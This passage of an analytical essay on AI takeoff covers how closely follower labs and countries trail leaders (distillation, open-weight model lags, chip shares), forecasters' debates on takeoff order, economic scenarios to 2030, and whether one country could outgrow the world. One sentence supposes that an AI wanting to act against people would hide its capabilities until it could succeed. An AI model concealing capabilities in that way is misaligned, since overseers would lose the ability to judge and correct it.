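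The argument assumes that OpenAI doesn't build GPT-9 first. OpenAI has GPT-8 before any customer does, pays only what it costs to run, and will probably have more chips for experiments. Tadepalli's formula for software progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough idea of how much buying access would help. A follower with a tenth of the leader's AI labour and a tenth of its chips for experiments would progress at 10% of the leader's pace. Buying as much AI labour as the leader uses would raise this to about 35%. The hired AIs would run on the leader's chips, leaving the follower's own chips free for experiments. The follower would still fall further behind unless it also copied the leader's discoveries. Overtaking seems plausible mainly if the follower has nearly as many chips as the leader, or if the leader pauses.

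The leader can also refuse to help. It could forbid customers to use its AI to build competing models, though it isn't clear how well it could enforce this, legally or technically. It would be more effective to keep the best model for its own staff and sell a weaker one, a narrow one, or products the AI has designed. It could also sell the best model but limit how much each customer uses it, which would work if AI research takes a lot of computation. These measures would cost the leader revenue it needs for chips, and they would all fail if someone stole the weights.

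### Whether large leads are possible

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the ease of catching up makes a decisive strategic advantage harder to get than supporters of an AI race assume. They describe progress as numbered capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to imagine that a country reaching some level N could dominate everyone at level N − 1. But perhaps no single level makes that much difference, and a country at level 30 can dominate only rivals still around level 15. A follower could then stay a few levels behind without losing its independence.

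Followers might stay that close for several reasons. If extra chips and data bring diminishing returns, moving the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, and followers can also use theft and distillation. A country that was losing badly might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles. This would stop the leader from getting further ahead, though it wouldn't improve the follower's AI.

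Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that the software loop could produce large leads if its returns didn't diminish quickly. This weakens the argument from levels, because a follower would then have to copy faster and faster to stay the same number of levels behind.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's release date and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

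| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown by 29 days since its release because no better open-weight model had come out in that time, so the lag measured on any one date depends heavily on who has released something recently.

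Raschka's method also measures the lag by how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The followers will take longer than that to reach the leaders' current level if they can't match the pace the leaders kept.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of starting date and index. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights, so the company was only 52 days behind by Raschka's measure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53). On Raschka's index, it was level with Fable 5.1.

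Epoch AI averaged open-weight models' lag behind closed models over the first five months of 2026, rather than relying on a single date. The lag was four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the lag doesn't seem to have shrunk.

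Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag implies that they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, finds a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's averages don't show such rapid convergence, and a few unusually strong releases could easily have produced the difference in trends.

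Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

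The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the earlier GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four to seven months. It did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short, narrow tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Older open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests, so followers may be catching up in this area. The longer lag on long attacks also suggests that a follower can match a leader's individual skills before it can combine them over a long task.

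Followers look closer than they are partly because of the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may try harder to do well on the public questions. Epoch suspects the same, and thinks its own estimate of the lag is more likely to be too low than too high.

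None of these figures directly measures a lag between countries. Among open-weight models, China's Kimi is about three months ahead of the American Ergo, but the closed models ahead of both are American.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public models probably understate the leaders' advantage, because companies hold back some of their strongest systems for safety or commercial reasons. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The correction depends on how long each side waits between finishing a model and releasing it:

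actual lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader waits four months to release a model and the follower waits one, a measured lag of three months is really six. Followers also have unreleased models, so the real lag could instead be shorter than the measured one. But followers have less to lose by releasing early, and Moonshot and Z.ai give away weights that a leader would keep private.

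Nobody outside the companies knows how long the typical delay is. In a December 5 joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months", but the companies are withholding the exact dates. The delay may also grow when it matters most, if AI becomes more valuable for research inside a company than for sale. Public comparisons could then show followers keeping pace while the leader's unreleased models got further ahead.

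### The same proofs from two companies

The leading companies are much closer to one another than open-weight models are to them, at least judging by public releases. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's main index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174. This five-point lead is more than half the average eight-point gap between closed and open-weight models earlier in the year, but one release can't show whether the lead will last.

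Recent mathematical results suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models are also close in capability. In October, both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT can be solved only in exponential time. On November 23, both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP. The companies also found cryptographic weaknesses separately, though they didn't say in their statement whether the weaknesses were the same or who found them first.

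If one company were a year ahead in this kind of mathematics, the other would be unlikely to solve the same long-standing problems in the same month. The first case also doesn't look like copying, because Anthropic says its model found the core of the refutation on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its own.

This is much weaker evidence that the two are exactly level. A proof shows that a model can solve the problem, but not how easily. One company might have needed a single attempt and the other thousands. Release dates are also a poor guide to when the work was finished. Two companies are unlikely to finish such a proof on the same day by chance, so it seems more likely that at least one already had a proof and released it because the other had just released theirs or was about to. Even knowing that a rival had made progress could help a company, because it would then know the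 problem was worth a lot of computing time.

A lead of a few weeks, or even two or three months, would fit all these results. A lead that short may be unimportant at today's pace, but it could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to who is ahead in AI research, where it is harder to check whether an idea is right. The results show nothing about how close Google or the Chinese companies are.

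### How much distillation explains

Chinese companies' public models are only months behind American ones, even though the companies have far fewer chips, and people disagree about how much of this is due to distillation. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies hid their requests behind proxy networks, shared premium subscriptions between developers, and used special techniques to extract the models' reasoning. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

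Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and the US agencies agree that it has legitimate uses, so that part of the dispute is about permission and scale.

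The official's claim is at least plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the computing power used to train leading language models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, a threefold saving from distillation equals eight to ten months of growth. Leaders' software also improves, which shortens the time saved, but it could still be as long as the whole lag Raschka measured. Without distillation, Chinese companies might be twice as far behind.

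But distillation can't be the whole explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1, the model it matched. That left Moonshot little time to collect Fable's outputs, train on them and test the result, so it almost certainly had a strong model already, perhaps built with help from older American models. MiniMax and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments also points to a lot of original research. Ergo's longer lag is harder to interpret. Amazon presumably has far more chips than Moonshot, but it may be less willing to break other American companies' terms of use, or its researchers may have been less successful.

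Distillation is probably one of the biggest reasons for the short lag, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. How much it contributes matters for American policy because, as Reuters points out, distillation could undercut restrictions on chip sales. If it is as important as the official believes, the lag should grow noticeably when American companies get better at blocking it or stop selling their best models.

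### Who has the chips

Chips matter for nearly every channel, and their distribution is one of the better guides to who can stay near the front. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the largest AI developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and other work.

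| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 or so |
| Meta's AI division | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 |
| World total in operation | 12–16 |

OpenAI therefore had about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. The five developers combined probably had less than half. No single company was close to controlling the world's supply, which is evidence against an imminent local takeoff based on chips alone.

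Computing power is becoming more concentrated, though. OpenAI's has recently quadrupled each year while the world's has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and both grew this much faster than the world, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Their customers can pay for some of this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, plus part of another. Evidently, a developer that is behind can make more money by renting its chips to a leader than by using them to compete.

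The imbalance between countries is larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese companies can reduce the gap by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to narrow much within two or three years. Even if the gap in computing power stays the same, leaders with more chips can run more AI researchers, so their lead in capability could grow as AI does more of the research.

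## Whether AI research or the wider economy changes first

If AI transforms research inside the leading companies before it transforms the wider economy, public models will become a poorer guide to who is ahead. Forecasters disagree about which will happen first.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano expected broad economic change first. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and over eight years before it first doubled in two. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says world output now doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would be about six times today's pace. On this view, everyone would notice something extraordinary happening well before the fastest phase.

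Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the opposite view in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on the essay followed by a discussion between the two. He expects economic output to stay near its usual trend while AI improves inside laboratories, until one system becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Someone could accept this order of events without expecting AI to kill everyone.

### Would weaker AI transform the economy?

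Christiano argues that somewhat worse AI will come first, because a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that it will have nearly as large an effect on growth as the full version. In support of the second claim, he argues that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, for the six months of enormous profits it would bring.

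Yudkowsky accepts the first step but not the second. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely.

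Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities could remain within easy reach for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and he expects them to take such improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky answers that a small design change evidently can produce very general ability, and that developers might find such a change before weaker AI has spread through the economy.

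They also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, while Yudkowsky thinks "before" might mean a month or an hour. Events have favoured Christiano. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, while people were still running the research. AI can therefore speed up AI research a lot without taking it over, and this stage has already lasted longer than the hour Yudkowsky thought possible.

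But that stage has arrived inside AI companies while the rest of the economy looks fairly normal, which fits Yudkowsky's order of events. His best argument for that order is that AI has to get past regulators, cautious managers and existing law to double world output, while a company needs hardly anyone's permission to use AI to improve its own software. Governments could already raise output considerably by allowing more housing and immigration, but they mostly don't, and an AI that could build houses would face the same planning rules.

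Christiano expects deployment delays to shrink as AI improves, with some systems having intermediate delays. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the intermediate period would last long enough for world output to double.

### Warning time

If growth sped up smoothly, Christiano's order of events would give years of warning. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the last. Output would double over four years, then over two, before it first doubled in a single year, so governments would have six years of extraordinary growth in which to react. They could study AI slightly below human level and prepare for what came next, though with so many companies and countries involved, nobody would have much control over the outcome.

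If AI research changes first, economic statistics give little or no warning, and safety methods have to be ready in advance. The signs would be inside AI companies, which can keep them secret. An AI that wanted to act against people would also have a reason to hide its capabilities until it could succeed.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would make good use of a warning even if they got one. He points to Covid, when regulators moved slowly and rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves.

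The two orders of events conflict less than the debate suggests, because Christiano's test measures only economic output. If a company built superintelligence in 2028, and robots and factories then took four years to double world output and two more to double it again, Christiano's prediction would probably come true. But the first doubling would come too late to warn anyone that superintelligence was coming.

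Christiano's own recent estimates make this a real possibility. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Recent growth has been far too slow for world output to complete a four-year doubling by then. He may not have changed his mind, since Astral Codex Ten reports that he had already given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also thinks the companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not good enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

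### Why some work changes sooner

A step that nobody can speed up limits the whole job. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them instant. The other 10 hours remain, so the job is only ten times as fast. If AI makes the rest of the work instant:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share of the work that AI can't speed up)

To make a 100-hour job 100 times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 99 of the hours. Yudkowsky gives vaccines as a real example. Researchers can already design one in about a day, so AI that does it in an hour would save less than a day, and testing and approval would still take months or years.

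How soon AI changes a field therefore depends on its slow steps. Four things matter most, and the table gives a rough comparison.

| Work | Can software check the result? | Physical action | Time for one test | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, if the proof is in a suitable format | No | Minutes to hours | No |
| Well-specified software | Usually | No | Minutes to hours | Rarely |
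| AI research | Partly | No | Hours to months | Rarely |
| Drug development | Only in part | Yes | Years for the largest trials | Yes |
| Construction | Only in part | Yes | Weeks to years | Yes |

Automatic checking, in which software scores attempts at a task, helps companies train AI and lets the AI check its own work as it goes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how this works in software engineering. The AI writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats. It makes many mistakes, but few of them stop it from finishing the task.

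By one estimate from early 2026, AI could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided they were easy to check and needed no new ideas. The tasks it could manage in METR's more varied collection were about a twentieth as long, and those it could manage in a random sample of AI companies' work were two or three times shorter still. So AI was far more advanced in one kind of programming than in others.

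Only some of the work in AI research is easy to check. That includes building research tools and writing efficient code for a clearly described experiment, but not choosing experiments or judging expensive training runs. When the author tried AI on two large software projects, it did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a difficult AI research task, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. AI research therefore shares some of the obstacles that slow AI down elsewhere, which is a problem for a simple version of the laboratories-first view.

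Mathematics has fewer of them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The first version for the proof checker Lean ran to 17.4 million lines, which a computer could check but nobody could have read in full. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

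Much office work also happens entirely on computers, but it's harder to check, and people get better at it by learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He blames the models' weak ability to learn.

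**Physical action** is further behind. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That is impressive for a model not specialised in robotics, but far from reliable. With the same chance of success at each task, the robot would finish a job of five such tasks in a row about 8% of the time. Real robots also break things, wear out and cost money to build.

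**Slow experiments and regulation** often occur together. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. However quickly AI designs a drug, patients still have to take it for long enough to show whether it works. Regulators could cut some of the paperwork, and better AI might choose drugs that fail less often, but neither would shorten the time patients take to respond to treatment.

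AI will probably change mathematics and easily checked software first, then the rest of AI research and office work, and then most physical industries. The last stage could follow quickly or take decades. Superhuman AI could design better robots and help people run more trials at once, but someone would still have to build the robots and wait for the trial results.

### An economic model to 2030

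*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, estimates how much AI could change the American economy by 2030. It divides the economy into tasks that either people or capital (machines, including computers) can perform. In their model, AI directly affects only the tasks in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of workers.

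Its direct effect on productivity is roughly:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

In this formula, m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of that work people do with AI, and a is the logarithmic gain on each piece of work. The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. In the middle scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Output rises by more than that because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors supply more of it.

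| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on work done with AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
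| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these scenarios. All three start from their estimate that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. To reach 30% in the extreme scenario, that share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

The extreme scenario is still only a borderline case of what Christiano had in mind. At 15.4% a year, output doubles about every four and a half years, and the economy reaches that pace only at the end of the period. His prediction was also about the whole world, while the scenario covers one rich country.

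Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so we can't learn much from growth figures over the next year about which one we are in. We may not learn much from them about AI research either. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that is right, it could happen while national statistics still look much the same in all three scenarios.

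Faster research in the wider economy adds little growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher and research spending rises in proportion. New ideas get harder to find, so if the extra spending continued, it would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%. Most of that gain would take decades, so by 2030 the stock is 0.6% larger.

But this isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion, because new ideas in the model never improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues treat any gains from self-improvement as already included in a, the assumed gain on each piece of work. They acknowledge that the model can't produce explosive growth from research and that its estimate of this effect is probably too low. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

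In the extreme scenario, output ends up between 21% and 43% above its level without AI, depending on assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. A shortage of chips or data centres could therefore hold back the economy even if AI were good enough to do the work.

### Where forecasters differ

Economists who forecast small effects often use similar arithmetic with smaller inputs. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario is slightly above a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and close to OECD figures. Forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023 are closer to the substantial scenario. Because the arithmetic multiplies capability, adoption and usefulness together, moderate disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about growth. None of the three differs by more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but the direct productivity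 gain is about 20 times as large in the extreme one.

The lower forecasts are reasonable if adoption stays slow, but much less convincing if they depend on AI's abilities staying close to today's.

Tom Davidson predicts much faster change in his 2023 model for Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. His forecast covers what AI can do, so businesses might take considerably longer to use it.

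Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts that chance above 50% and thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

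They disagree mainly about the software loop. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and little new real-world data. If that is right, AI has to improve alongside chip production and experience in the rest of the economy, so research can't get so far ahead. But Erdil's forecast has also changed a lot. The first part of a 2025 interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would put it around 2055. The change is only roughly 15 years because definitions vary.

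A Redwood Research author held an intermediate view on AI research, estimating a probability of just under 30% that AI would fully automate it by the end of 2028. This was about double the previous estimate and came before METR's finding about Anthropic.

Erdil's date of 2040 and Kokotajlo's date of 2027 refer to different events. AI could take over AI research in 2027 but not nursing, building and all other work until 2040. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be rapid progress, but folding laundry is a small part of the physical economy.

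Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research will change substantially before most of the economy does. At one leading company, AI has already sped up research by more than the substantial scenario expects it to raise national output by 2030. The case for research changing *completely* before the economy changes much is weaker, because the need to choose ideas and run large experiments could delay full automation of research while simpler uses of AI spread.

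### Who gains first

If the economy changes first, the gains begin with companies that sell AI, their suppliers, and industries that can use AI before it is perfect. Software is the clearest example. Translation is another, since it is lightly regulated and a few mistakes are often tolerable. Self-driving cars could also bring large early gains, but only where governments allow them. A global takeoff is more likely in this case because rivals can copy products that are already on sale.

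If AI research changes first, the leading AI companies gain first, especially those with the most chips. Their early gain is faster research, which might not show up in revenue. A company that keeps its best AI in-house also gives rivals less to copy, so the takeoff is more likely to be local. Industries where tests are cheap would probably benefit next, and drug companies and builders much later.

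Workers in the first industries to change won't necessarily gain. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages in the jobs that AI directly affects end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without it, and nearly 18% of those workers are unemployed. Wages in other jobs are 34% higher, because the economy still needs electricians and care workers and AI can't replace them. Income from capital rises by 81%. Companies that control a slow step in production could also benefit from scarcity. If AI produced thousands of promising drugs, a firm able to run large clinical trials might earn more from the drugs than the firm that designed them.

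## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that gains early from AI might keep growing faster than the others until it produced almost all of the world's output. Tom Davidson makes a tentative case for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by getting richer, so he leaves aside the possibility that others would use force to stop it.

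### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Davidson's argument has four steps:

- Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at eight.
- AI and robots that can do all human work would let a country turn output into more labour. At the moment it can build another factory, but not the people to staff it.
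- More labour produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Together with the feedback loops that economies already have, this makes growth superexponential.
- If two countries follow the same accelerating path, the one with the larger economy is further along it and grows faster.

He illustrates the last step with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. With k = 0.001, economies that start at 25 and 18 develop like this:

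| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 18 | 1.8% | 1.4 times |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 39 | 3.9% | 2.6 times |
| 38 | 500 | 50% | 57 | 5.7% | 8.8 times |

The smaller economy stays about 15.6 years behind the larger one, so the gap in size between them widens. The same happens between AI projects whose growth is hyperbolic.

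The larger economy would become infinite in year 40, which is impossible, but Davidson's argument doesn't depend on growth getting that fast. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 2^7 = 128 times as much as the follower, or over 99% of their combined output. The fast growth would have to last 14 years to open a gap that large, but the gap would open sooner if output doubled in weeks, which Davidson thinks might eventually happen.

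Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. The third step is also weaker than it looks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy using existing production methods would double about once a year. It would double at that rate whatever its size, because twice as many robots and factories produce twice as much. Growth would therefore be exponential and very fast, but a large country would grow no faster than a small one that automated at the same time. Only a head start would increase a country's output relative to its rival's, and a two-year head start would quadruple that ratio.

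Size matters only if the larger economy also improves its technology faster than others and keeps the improvements to itself. Binder expects technology to change enormously after a few doublings, but it is much less clear whether the improvements would stay in one country.

### Trade and the need for a majority

The equation treats each country as self-contained. Davidson argues that if countries trade, the trading group as a whole grows faster as it gets larger. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, their combined output would start at 75 and US output at 25. With k = 0.001 again, the group would reach 750 after 12 years while the United States would reach 36, so the US share of world output would fall from 25% to under 5%.

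In this example, every country gets advanced AI at the same time. A country that got it first might produce more than half of world output by the time the others caught up, and it could then outgrow them even if it refused to trade. The first objection therefore changes the conclusion from "the largest economy wins" to "an economy or trading bloc with more than half of world output wins".

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1:3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70% of the total. China starts at about 1:4, so the same rise would give it two-thirds.

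The comparison shows that leading an economic transformation can greatly increase a country's share of world output, but it's weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter to over 70%. Britain's rise took four centuries, much of it before the Industrial Revolution, and still left Britain with less than a tenth. Multiplying a small share by eight is also much easier than multiplying a large one, which requires the rest of the world's share to shrink far more.

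Davidson observes that the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output, so a bloc of them wouldn't need to repeat Britain's rise. His figures are about 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. Other allies, such as South Korea, would add a little more.

A majority that small gives a bloc very little advantage unless growth becomes extraordinarily fast. With the same k, a bloc with 50.5% is about five months ahead of the other 49.5%. If output can never double in less than a year, that lead is 0.4 of a doubling, and the bloc would end up about 1.3 times as large as the rest of the world. To outgrow everyone else, the bloc would need faster growth than that, or a lead in AI as well as its slight majority.

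### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would greatly reduce output everywhere, perhaps to a third of its previous level, but a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half of what remained.

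How much this would hurt depends on how quickly the economy grows. Recovering from a threefold fall in output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is nearly 50 years if output doubles every 30 years, 19 months if it doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. The leader might avoid the fall by reducing its dependence gradually. Because it could credibly threaten to stop trading, it might also negotiate a deal that let it keep trading and still pull ahead.

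This reply assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of it because it relies on foreign chips and machinery, while the rest of the world loses only one-third of its output. The leader's share falls to about 43%, which is no longer a majority. But the rest of the world would also lose access to the leader's AI, so it could lose more than the leader. After this objection, Davidson concludes that the leader needs a majority and a willingness to be poorer for a while.

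### Keeping the technology at home

Countries that are behind can also grow by copying what others have discovered, as Japan, South Korea and China did in the twentieth century. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection. If technology spreads freely, the growth rate in his equation depends on the whole world's output, so economies of size 25 and 18 speed up together and stay in the same ratio.

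To outgrow the world, a leader would have to stop this from happening by keeping out spies and hackers, and by limiting the use of its AI abroad because rivals can distil it. Even announcements can reveal a lot. OpenAI made models similar to o1 much easier to build when it published a graph of how o1's performance improved with more computing power at the time of use. Physical products seem even harder to protect, because a rival needs only a few robots to take apart and study.

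The leading country's own companies would erode its lead by selling abroad. If an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, both firms gain, and other German firms learn something about how to build such machines. This spread of knowledge lowers America's future share of world output, but the seller loses nothing from it, so the government would have to ban the sale or charge for the knowledge.

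Davidson also expects AI to be most valuable when companies combine it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. An American AI might tell workers in Germany how to convert a factory to make robots. If American AI companies competed for the contract, the factory's owners might keep most of the profit. The robots would then build more robots in Germany, so manufacturing could stay spread across countries. American companies might avoid this by buying foreign factories, or by instructing their AIs not to help anyone copy their technology. But the output would still count as German, and the German government could tax it.

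*The industrial explosion* supports the first part of this picture. It predicts that early gains in physical production will come from AI directing human workers, before robots can replace them. These gains would go to countries with many workers and factories as well as to the country with the best AI.

Given this objection, the leader needs a majority, a willingness to accept losses, and a strong, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading in order to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson doubts that the United States would make such an effort against other democracies. A small group that had seized power might, especially if AIs obedient to it ran the government and much of the economy.

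He thinks it's more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls from chips to advanced AI. China could lead a similar bloc if it had the best AI. The American government showed some willingness to restrict AI itself when, according to Binder, it placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after the model's release. But keeping up such controls for years would cost AI companies a great deal of revenue.

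### The precedent

Imagine that 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25 in the same way. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

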